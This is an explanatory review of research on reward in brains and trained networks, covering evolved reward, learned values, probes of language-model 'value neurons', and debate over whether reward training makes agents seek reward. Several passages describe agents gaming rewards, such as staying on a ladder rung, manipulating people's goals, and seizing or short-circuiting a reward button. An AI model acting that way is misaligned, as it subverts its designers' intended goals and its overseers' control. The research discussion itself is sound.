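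Singh and colleagues used two simulations to show why it can work badly for evolution to reward fitness itself, for example with one unit for each child. In the first, an agent lived on a grid with two boxes in the corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. The experimenters tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open.

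In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, so it favoured opening boxes even when they were empty. The agent spent the first half of its life "playing" with the boxes, and by the time food appeared it had learned to reach and open them. Some reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

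In the second simulation, a bird looked for a worm at the ends of three corridors. It could see the worm only when it was on the same square, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves with a learned model that could not keep track of where it had already looked, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The best reward function was:

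reward = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same place. Repeating a move after 2 steps earns about 0.49, and after 100 steps about 0.98. Most of the reward therefore came from doing something the bird had not done recently.

| What the bird was rewarded for | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
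|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating and making moves it had not made recently | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck, because its faulty model kept sending it to the wrong places. A reward for novelty made up for this weakness. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between rewards such as food and rewards such as play. Sex is more directly connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it.

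Animal research supports the idea that some curiosity is innate. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. The simulations show why evolution might reward such behaviour, but they can't show what it rewards in people, since the experimenters chose which features the reward functions could use. Human rewards may also depend on more than a person's visible behaviour. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that such rewards, including curiosity, are rare in textbooks but central to the human brain.

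De Font-Reaulx raises two objections to the view that reward is an innate signal. First, the view seems to make science and love mere means of producing the signals that food, sex and safety produce. Second, it implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers the signal directly (wireheading). Yet people regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem, and can sometimes stop themselves. Both objections assume that whatever trains people's values is also what they ultimately pursue. Someone who thinks evolution fixed the reward signal could drop this assumption, but would then need another account of what people pursue.

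### Goals as rewards

Juechems and Summerfield start from the goals. They extend the homeostatic theory that revived Hull's idea of drive, in which the brain compares the body's state with a set point, such as a normal level of water. They suggest that people also acquire set points for things like financial security, moral worth or professional status. Reward is then progress:

reward = distance from the set points before − distance after

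Suppose a woman is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Her straight-line distance from her set points is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units, and her reward is the amount by which that distance shrinks. A unit of water reduces it to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A unit of food reduces it to √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. Water is more rewarding because she needs it more, and no outside source has to supply the reward.

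The theory also makes some large decisions easier to describe. A school student could not compare every possible future by its total reward. Juechems and Summerfield think she first picks a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then looks for steps that bring it closer, such as studying for her exams instead of seeing friends. They also cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to stop work once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days. A driver who wanted to maximise earnings would work longer on those days.

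Some of the brain evidence is suggestive. In one experiment, people made a series of separate gambles and had no reason to keep track of their winnings, yet activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, followed the running total. A brain that measures progress towards a goal would need a record like this. In another experiment, people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in one frontal region reflected how far each choice corrected the imbalance. But because people were paid to keep the numbers balanced, the experiment can't show that they would seek balance for its own sake.

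The main difficulty is explaining where goals come from. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this problem and admit they don't know how people set goals, though they suspect that other people's suggestions, advertising and some arbitrariness all contribute. De Font-Reaulx makes the same objection and adds that a goal like proving a theorem works very differently in the mind from a taste for calories. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that some behaviour has nothing to do with a set point, as when someone who is already full takes another bite of dessert.

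### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own solution is that innate reward signals update values, while the mind pursues a hidden quantity he calls basic value. The signals are evidence about that quantity. He compares them to light on the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away an object is.

On this view, a TD learner can find the right values as long as the signal is correct on average. Suppose a food has a basic value of 2, and its taste produces signals that vary evenly between 1 and 3. The errors cancel out, and the learned value settles around 2. But if the food is so sweet that the signal is always 5, the learned value settles at 5 and stays there no matter how many more meals follow. In a similar example from De Font-Reaulx, healthy eating is what matters and sugar is the signal.

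Such a learner can also correct its values by reasoning. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less. Similarly, a person who knows that a button produces the reward signal can discount the signal, as they would an optical illusion they recognise.

The theory fits the fact that people criticise their own pleasures, but it is hard to test because its updates have the same form as ordinary TD learning, so conditioning experiments can't easily distinguish them. The doughnut example also has a simpler explanation. The person may value both sweetness and health, and learn from the label that the doughnut is unhealthy. Addiction is a harder case for the theory, because people can know exactly how a drug misleads them and still want it. De Font-Reaulx could reply that illusions also persist after we understand them, but then understanding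 the signal offers less protection than the theory first suggests.

It is also unclear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as the quantity that motivates a person in proportion to its size, and says that nothing in the world has to match it. In his example, a man named Kurt pursues holiness, and we could explain everything Kurt does even if holiness doesn't exist. But if nothing has to match basic value, it is hard to say what makes the sugar signal wrong, except that it conflicts with other things the person believes or feels.

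### How learned things become rewards

People value many things that no innate circuit could detect, such as money or good marks. They might value these only as means to innate rewards, or they might have come to value them as ends. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews evidence that people do come to value such things as ends, mainly through a process psychologists call conditioned reinforcement.

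In a typical experiment, rats learn that a cue comes before food, and later press a lever that produces only the cue. They may be pressing because they hope for food, rather than because they value the cue for itself. So in 2005, Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a cue preceded sugar water, then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever to get the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself, because its cached value had entered the reward function that the rats used to choose actions.

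Alternatively, the cue may have made the rats expect tasty food in general, which is how Dayan and Berridge explain other cues whose effects persist. Later work on rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex gives Rigoli's reading some support. It suggests that this region matters when a rat seeks a cue as a means to food, but not when it seeks the cue for its own sake, so the two kinds of seeking may depend on different parts of the brain.

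A cue can also gain value from another cue. Rescorla taught animals that a light predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the light, without giving any food in the second stage. When the food later lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. The tone's value therefore seems to have become independent of the food. But researchers have not yet tested whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its value.

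Rigoli suggests that this tendency evolved because it simplifies planning. Money is useful in so many situations that a person can seek it directly, without working out each time what it will buy.

Rigoli also proposes that people can adopt an end just by seeing someone else pursue it. The best evidence comes from children aged three to five. At first, giving them plastic discs for correct answers did not improve their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children had done to earn them, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli argues that the discs had become ends, because the children had never seen them paired with another reward. But the children may have wanted the discs to be like the others, in which case the discs were a means to a social reward that is probably innate.

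Acquired rewards usually fade if the innate reward stops following them, but human values often last much longer. Rigoli cites evidence that people form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults, long after their parents stop praising them for good behaviour.

### Learning a caregiver's rewards

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) suggest that this persistence arises because a child learns to predict a caregiver's approval, then uses the predictions as rewards when the caregiver is away. They tested the idea on simulated agents trained with PPO. Each agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles, and a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045.

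After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped reaching the square, because moving still incurred a penalty and no longer brought any reward. The agent stopped only because it was still learning after the caregiver left.

Another agent had a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. Once the caregiver had left, the agent learned from these predictions instead:

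total reward = reward from the environment + (caregiver's reward if present, otherwise predicted reward)

After its caregiver left, the agent that learned from its own predictions still reached the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn new tasks without the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then gave them grids with five. The agent that learned from its own predictions did significantly better than one with frozen parameters, and did not differ significantly from one that still received the caregiver's real rewards. The researchers suggest that a reward may be easier to generalise than a policy, because the network has to evaluate only one action at a time rather than a whole route.

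In another test, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached the square. A boulder blocked the second agent's way, so the first agent had to move it. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver left if it had the internal rewards, but stopped if it didn't. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people feel when they help someone.

The method depends on how well the agent has learned the caregiver's rewards. When the experimenters trained the prediction network on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the square less often. It had found a loop of actions for which the network wrongly predicted high reward. Even a well-trained network can learn the wrong goal from praise. A real parent might praise a child for moving the boulder because the child's part is then done, but an agent that took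 this praise literally would learn that moving boulders is the goal.

The experiments show that internal rewards can preserve and extend what an agent has learned from others, but not that children have such a system, because the experimenters built it in. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note a resemblance to training language models from human feedback, but there developers normally use the reward model to train the language model and then stop, whereas the simulated child keeps learning from its own predictions.

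### When a means is scored as an end

A person's choice doesn't always show whether they want the thing itself or something it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sees a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may love vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that treats vegetables as her goal would cook more of them.

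Marklund and colleagues use an example with three situations to show that even a small mistake of this kind can produce the worst possible result. An agent starts in a situation with a reward of 0. From there, it can try to reach an intermediate situation with a reward of −1, and then a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the start. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the start has a 1% chance of success. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

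Suppose the designer gives the intermediate step a score of +1 instead of −1, because it leads to something good. The full cycle then scores 101 over 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step. Staying at the intermediate step scores 1 per step, so the agent never goes on to the goal. An error of 2 points on a scale of 100 therefore leaves the agent with a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

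An agent rewarded for a step toward a goal can get stuck on that step if it can't return to the goal often and can repeat or prolong the step, even though the step has little worth in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their small example, but they describe a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent that learned its rewards from human judgments had to use a ladder to get a key. The rewards were high when it climbed the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung.

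Methods that learn rewards from people's choices are likely to mistake value for reward, because people choose partly by what they expect to happen next. Common methods assume that a choice between two short sequences of steps reflects only the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge them partly by where they lead, such a method learns the value of each situation instead of its reward, even with unlimited data.

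Evolution also rewards means to an end. The agents in Singh and colleagues' simulations did well with such rewards because the experimenters selected reward functions by how much the agents ate, which ruled out functions that made agents open boxes without eating. Dayan's account of liking includes another safeguard, since an early reward for a sweet taste disappears if no nutrients follow. A person who comes to value money for itself may have neither safeguard. Earning is easy to repeat, and a miser can keep earning without ever buying what the money was for.

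### Should AI pursue what human brains count as reward?

Some researchers want AI systems to learn what people value and act on it, but people's choices, desires and beliefs about what is good can conflict. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) asks which values such a system should learn. He considers the human reward function, which he defines as a person's innate tendency to treat certain things as valuable for the purpose of learning. Food and some kinds of social contact would count, but books, sports and particular friendships would not, because people have to learn to value them. The proposal is attractive because innate values seem more fundamental, since learned values depend on them and on a person's experiences.

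Butlin's test is whether a life that scored highly on the reward function would be good for the person living it. Such a life would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little pain. It might lack knowledge and achievement, unless progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers think.

He also gives three reasons for doubt. If reward is a signal inside the brain, a machine could maximise it by stimulating the brain directly. If reward is pleasure, a convincing simulation of a good life would score as well as a real one. And people may not have a single reward function, because the brain seems to have several systems for learning values, which may use different reward functions. If Juechems and Summerfield are right, people may not have a reward function at all.

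The effect of having an AI maximise a person's reward depends on what reward is. If evolution fixed the reward function, an AI could in principle discover it, but maximising it would mean satisfying drives that only roughly served reproductive success, including a taste for sugar that now makes many people ill. If reward is progress towards goals, the AI would have to learn each person's goals, and it could raise the person's reward by persuading them to adopt easier ones. If reward signals are only evidence of what a person wants, an AI that maximised them would make that evidence misleading.

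Rigoli's findings raise a problem for Butlin's definition. If people acquire new ends during their lives, a reward function that includes only innate ends omits much of what they care about. An AI that followed it would have no reason to protect a particular friendship if a new friend could provide the same social reward. But if we include acquired ends, the reward function loses the stability that made it attractive, because upbringing and imitation can change it, and the AI could too.

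The same uncertainty affects methods already in use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that training from human feedback and direct preference optimization both assume that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. A developer can fit such a function to people's choices even if nothing in their brains corresponds to it, so a good fit doesn't show that the function captures what people ultimately want, as the example of Alice's vegetables illustrates.

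## Do trained networks contain anything like a reward system?

An artificial network is much easier to inspect than a brain, because researchers can record and change every unit in it. They have used this access to look for signals of value and prediction error inside language models.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the list has 8,192 numbers. To find out whether a hidden state contains certain information, researchers keep the model's parameters fixed and train a probe, a small separate predictor that takes the hidden state as its input. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a person's age from an X-ray, although nothing in the body uses that estimate.

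An ablation tests whether the model uses particular units. Researchers silence the units, often by setting them to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. A large effect means the units matter for the task, but it doesn't show what they contribute.

### Predicting success from a few units

Xu and colleagues gave language models problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. They used TD learning to train a probe to predict, from a model's hidden states, whether each answer would be correct. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In effect, the probe was a new critic added to the model, which was the actor. Because the TD learning happened in the probe, the probe's success doesn't show that the model itself learns this way.

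Xu and colleagues then tested the probe on new questions, using only the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had started its answer. They also gradually removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of its inputs left. They call these remaining units "value neurons".

Each of these "neurons" is one number in the hidden state. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead use the word for units inside a layer's processing step, and find these units easy to describe and predict. Their result doesn't establish whether the value neurons are equally easy to interpret.

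The value neurons predict success only moderately well. Given one question that the model goes on to answer correctly and one that it gets wrong, the probe gave the first a higher score 67% of the time on average across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone achieved 62%, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard a question looks. Still, the hidden states were more informative than the confidence ratings the models gave when asked, which achieved only 52%.

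Although a few units are enough to predict success, the others may also contain the information. Reinforcement learning probably didn't create the signal. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B, a base model, with two versions of it trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning, and selected the top 1% of units in each. About 44% of the units selected in the base model were also selected in either trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This suggests that a probe could already use something in the base model to predict success before reinforcement learning.

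### Silencing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues next set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, and compared this with zeroing a random 1% of units in the same layer. The 7-billion-parameter model normally solved 75.2% of MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without the value neurons | Accuracy without random units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
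| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy by about 38 percentage points on MATH500 and 40 on GSM8K, both sets of mathematics problems, but by only 16 on ARC, a set of science questions. These neurons may matter most for mathematics, since the probe that identified them was trained on mathematics problems. But a general disruption could produce the same pattern if the mathematics problems take more steps to solve. If each step still had a 99% chance of being right, a 3-step answer would be correct 97% of the time and a 200-step answer only 13% of the time.

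The size of the drop is also a reason to doubt that these units only represent value. A model that lost only its estimate of its chances of success should still be able to solve easy problems, but without the value neurons in layer 5, the model solved almost none.

One of two possible confounds that Xu and colleagues name is that some of the units may have unusually large activations, so that zeroing them disturbs the model whatever they represent. They checked this in layer 2 by silencing four other kinds of units and weights that earlier researchers had identified as unusual or influential. Removing "massive activations" left accuracy at 76.0%, and the most harmful of the four ablations reduced it only to 65.8%. These results make the explanation less likely for layer 2, but they did not repeat the comparison in layer 5, where the collapse was worst.

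The other confound is that the selected units may vary. If the model answers the same questions again, its answers will differ somewhat, and a probe trained on them may pick out different units. Which units count as "value neurons" would then depend partly on the particular probe and not only on the model.

Zeroing a unit can also mislead because the unit may never be at zero in normal use, so the later layers receive a hidden state unlike any they have learned to handle. The main analysis in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by replacing a unit's activation with the one it has on a different input. That study looked for units specialised for particular kinds of task, and zeroing led to the same broad conclusion as replacement, so zeroing doesn't always mislead. But the two methods may not agree for the value neurons.

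A more informative experiment would raise or lower the activity of the value neurons by a moderate amount and see whether the model behaved as if its chances of success had changed. For example, it might start checking an answer it would otherwise have accepted. Xu and colleagues suggest targeted steering of these neurons as a next step.

### A dopamine signal without a reward

The same researchers also looked for units that track changes in the model's chance of success as it writes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem after its first paragraph, and finding the key step in the second raises the chance to 80%. Without discounting, the TD error for the second paragraph is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the third paragraph is routine and the chance stays at 80%, the error is 0.

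Xu and colleagues estimated these errors by sampling and trained a second probe to predict them from the average activations in each paragraph. A small share of the units was again enough for the prediction, and the researchers call these units "dopamine neurons". One of them, unit 1517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found an important step and dipped when it made a mistake.

The overall relationship is weaker than this example suggests. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the estimated errors averaged 0.28 across all layers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. That average counts only changes of more than 0.3 in the chance of success. Including changes down to 0.1 lowered the average to 0.15.

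Even so, the probe helped models solve more problems. Xu and colleagues had three models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the version the probe scored highest. The models solved 72.3% of the problems on average, compared with 66.1% with a random choice and 67.3% with a choice based on the model's own estimate of whether each version was right.

A monkey's dopamine neurons respond when juice arrives or fails to arrive, but the language model receives nothing comparable while it writes, because the checker scores the answer only after it is finished. The model's units can therefore reflect how well the answer seems to be going, but not the difference between the actual reward and the expected one. They are also hard to tell apart from units that simply respond to signs of a breakthrough or a mistake.

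The second difference is that dopamine changes synapses. In the blocking experiments, an artificial burst of dopamine made rats learn about a light they would otherwise have ignored. Nobody has shown that activity in the "dopamine neurons" changes a language model's weights or otherwise causes the model to learn. A probe outside the model reads that activity, and in the search experiment a program outside the model chose the paragraphs. Xu and colleagues describe the names as an analogy in computational role and say they don't establish a biological correspondence.

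One experiment offers some evidence that the two sets of units are connected. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers moved the peaks and dips of unit 1517, whereas zeroing a random 20% hardly affected them. But zeroing just 1% of the value neurons severely impairs the model's reasoning, so zeroing 20% would probably disturb many later units, not just unit 1517.

### Teaching a model with its own predictions

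Engineers can supply the missing connection to learning. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) introduce POISE, a method that uses a linear probe on a model's hidden states to provide the baseline for training that same model. The probe uses the hidden states from the question and the reasoning, along with the model's uncertainty about each token, to estimate how often the model answers the question correctly. PPO needs a second large network to provide the baseline, while GRPO needs many answers to each question, which leaves room for fewer questions in each round of training. POISE needs only the probe and two answers per question.

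The baseline for each answer is the average reward that the probe predicts from the other answer's hidden states. Suppose the probe predicts 0.7 from the second answer's hidden states. The first answer's advantage is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if it is correct and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 if it is wrong. If the probe used the first answer's own hidden states instead, its prediction might depend on whether that answer was correct. It would then predict nearly 1 for correct answers and nearly 0 for wrong ones, so the advantage would be close to 0 in both cases and the model would learn almost nothing.

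Choi and colleagues found that the probe predicted success about as well as a separate critic as large as the model, and often better. The probe had an advantage because only it could draw on a written answer. With the same amount of computation, two models also performed better when trained with POISE than with DAPO, a strong method based on GRPO.

In this system, the information in a model's hidden states helps to change its weights. However, the probe and the weight-update rule belong to the training program, so the model has no such loop of its own once training ends. Neuroscientists had already used a similar design to model the brain. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained one network to make decisions while a second network used the first one's activity to predict future reward and guide its learning.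 The comparison with an actor and critic is much closer here than in an ordinary language model, because the designers built both parts and connected them.

### Expecting success without pursuing it

A system can predict success without wanting it, just as a student can be sure of passing an exam and not care about the result. The prediction that a language model's value neurons make before the answer begins is about the question as a whole, so it doesn't favor one answer over another. It might still affect how the model works, for example by making it more careful with hard questions, but a correlation with success can't show that it does.

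A signal that guided the model's choices would have to distinguish between the tokens the model could write next. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) describes a way to look for such a signal. The researchers add different candidate tokens to the same unfinished piece of reasoning. Before the model writes anything further, a probe uses a small number of units to predict each candidate's relative long-run value.

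*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead infers values from an agent's choices. It assumes that the agent tends to move to whichever next situation has the highest value, then searches for values that fit the agent's actual choices and that a simple formula can compute from its activations. It does this separately for activations before and after the agent has reasoned about what to do. These values are closer to motivation than a prediction of correctness is, because they concern what the agent does. But they may only summarise choices that the agent made by some other process. To show that the values cause the choices, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see the choices change.

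### Learning without changing the weights

The evidence for a TD-like signal is stronger in models that learn from their prompt. A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Its weights stay fixed, so what it learns exists only in its activations and is lost when it starts on a new prompt.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simple game in which Llama 3 70B chose left or right twice per round. The first choice led to one of two situations and brought no reward. The second brought a reward that depended on both choices. The prompt recorded each choice and its reward, so in this experiment reward did reach the model. Over 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven, the model often found the best pair of choices. The smaller 8-billion-parameter version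 did no better than chance.

A Q-learning algorithm fitted the model's choices better than an algorithm based only on the next reward, and much better than a rule of repeating whatever the model had done most often before. This alone doesn't show that the model computes TD errors, since different processes can lead to the same choices. Demircan and colleagues therefore examined the model's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A single feature is often easier to interpret than a single number in the hidden state.

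One feature, a little under halfway through the model, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the Q-learning algorithm, which means it accounted for about a third of their variation. Its activation jumped when the model received an unexpected reward or entered an unexpected situation. When the researchers switched this feature off, the model did significantly worse at the game, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with TD errors did not make the choices less like Q-learning.

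The results were similar when the model had to predict the moves of other agents finding their way across a grid. It predicted better when the prompt showed the agents' true rewards than when it showed random ones, so it was not just memorising the moves. Switching off four TD-like features made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off four other features had very little effect.

A third experiment involved no reward. The model read the names of points visited on a random walk around a network, and had to predict the next name. Demircan and colleagues again found features that resembled TD errors, but for predictions about which points would come up later. The model may therefore have a general way of learning sequences from its mistakes, which it also applies to reward. Some neuroscientists have proposed something similar for dopamine, to explain why it responds to changes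 that don't affect an animal's total reward.

These features come closer to a teaching signal than anything Xu and colleagues found, because removing one impairs learning. They work faster than dopamine's effect on synapses, but brains may also have a fast process of this kind. That idea came partly from experiments with artificial networks. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights of a recurrent network, one whose activity carries over from each step to the next. The network received information about its rewards as an input. After training on many related tasks, its activity implemented a second learning algorithm, which could be quite different from the first.

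Suppose a network has practised on thousands of pairs of slot machines, and in every pair one machine always pays and the other never does. The training algorithm may change the network's weights only slightly after each result. But over many pairs, the network can learn to switch machines after a single loss and then stay with the winner. It can then make that switch without any change in its weights, because its activity records what has just happened.

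Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the brain works this way too. In their theory, dopamine gradually adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and this creates a second reinforcement learning process that takes place entirely in that region's activity. Later studies have looked for such a process in brains. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) attribute it to one part of the prefrontal cortex in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. The title of a study by Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, links it to altered prefrontal activity.

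If Wang and colleagues' theory is right, a signal can teach an animal something without changing its synapses. The "dopamine neurons" in language models could then have a similar role, for instance if a dip in their activity made a model go back and correct a mistake. Xu and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether this happens. In the theory, reward trains a network to learn from reward. Llama developed its TD-like features without that training. Demircan and colleagues stress that it had learned only to predict the next token.

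### A goal that researchers could move

Older research looked for what a network pursues, rather than for its predictions of reward. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters trained by reinforcement learning to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

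The network's choice depended on the maze's layout. Using three distances, Mini and colleagues correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps to it. In this respect it was a little like an animal that finds food harder to resist when the food is in view.

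About halfway through the network, the maze appears as 128 grids of activations. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these 11 grids, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap changed that move in only 11% of cases.

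The researchers could redirect the network by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The network then often went to the corresponding spot in the maze instead of the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese redirected it more effectively than editing all 11 grids, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

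This is stronger evidence about motivation than a probe can give, because changing the activations changed where the network went. But the activations the researchers changed represented a location, not an expectation of reward. The cheese and the corner had both accompanied reward throughout training, and each could still attract the network afterwards, when the network no longer received any reward.

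## Does training on reward make an agent want reward?

The maze-solving network had no information about the reward, so it could hardly have pursued the reward. But a language model's training data includes descriptions of how developers train such models, and the model can estimate how a grader will score its answer, so it could aim at the score instead of the task.

Alex Turner, one of the researchers who studied the maze-solving network, argued in 2022 that training on reward need not produce a reward optimiser. He uses this term for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather see someone press its reward button than see the rubbish in the bin. Many people assume that training on reward must produce such an agent, since textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward.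 People usually refer to Turner's argument by its conclusion, that reward is not the optimization target.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Policy-gradient training makes an action more likely after a high return. Turner describes this as strengthening the thoughts and decisions that led to the action. In his example, someone goes out for pizza after thinking that it will be fun to see friends and that the pizza shop is nearby. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the thoughts that led there become more likely to guide the person next time. None of those thoughts was about reward, so the reward did not strengthen a desire for reward.

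The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. Learning later what the button does gives the robot no motive to press it, because the robot has never learned to care about having its own computations strengthened. If it cares about putting rubbish in bins, it may even have a reason to avoid the button, since it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press the button instead of picking up rubbish.

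A simple robot can't foresee the consequences of pressing the reward button, and Turner accepts that one accidental press early in training would make another more likely. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand those consequences. His claim is therefore about what training tends to produce, and he allows that some agents could become reward optimisers.

Turner points out that mathematical proofs about reward maximization don't apply to real agents. The proofs show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm will arrive at the policy with the highest return, which presses the button if pressing it brings more reward than cleaning. One of those conditions is that the agent explores thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

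Another argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so for agents that want it. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly want other things. Selection also doesn't favour one goal over another when both lead to the same behaviour. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects equally for wanting the object, wanting red things and wanting reward. This is a good reply to the claim that reward must become the goal. But an agent could still end up wanting reward, and something other than selection has to explain which of these goals it acquires.

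### Designers, planners and red buttons

Some critics agree that a policy need not aim at reward, but argue that researchers may select for policies that do. Researchers compare algorithms by how much reward the resulting agents get, and they improve or abandon the ones that do badly. One critic guessed that a maze-solving agent trained with Dreamer, an algorithm built for high performance, would look more like a reward maximiser than the network Turner studied. Turner thought this selection was probably too weak to produce agents that care about reward. The guess would also be hard to confirm, since an agent that always reaches the cheese may be aiming at the cheese rather than the reward for reaching it.

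The same critic suggested that an agent might pursue reward without valuing it. For example, a man captured by aliens and trained with a score would be unlikely to care about the score for its own sake, but he might work hard to raise it so that the aliens stop. Another participant objected that the man already has goals before training, whereas an untrained network has none. This objection is weaker for a network that acquired goals in an earlier stage of training.

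Turner's argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, and an agent that plans could behave differently. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses whichever plan it expects to bring the most reward, would take over its own reward signal. Real planners rely on what they have learned, so their behaviour depends on how they score a plan. Suppose a robot has earned a reward of 1 for each item of rubbish it picked up and has never touched its reward button. If it scores plans by the values it has learned for situations, it might score picking up three items at 3 and pressing the button ten times at close to 0. If it scores plans by the reward it predicts, and the prediction draws on its knowledge of the button, it would score ten presses at 10.

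Steven Byrnes, whose account of the salt experiment appeared earlier, expects the first result from agents trained by TD learning. He thinks they come to want mainly the noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before reward, rather than the reward signal itself. In his example, an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. The agent will probably want the button pressed, and it will take control of the button if it can. But it won't necessarily open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even though this would bring just as much reward. If it short-circuited the wire even once, its values would change and it would want to do it again.

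Someone who discussed this with Byrnes objected that it would hold only within a narrow range of intelligence. A dim agent might be satisfied with a video of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and a slightly cleverer one still would notice the wire. Byrnes replied that the agent would soon learn that videos bring no reward. Understanding the wire, however, wouldn't change the values the agent uses to judge plans, and by those values cutting into the wall would ruin the thing it values most.

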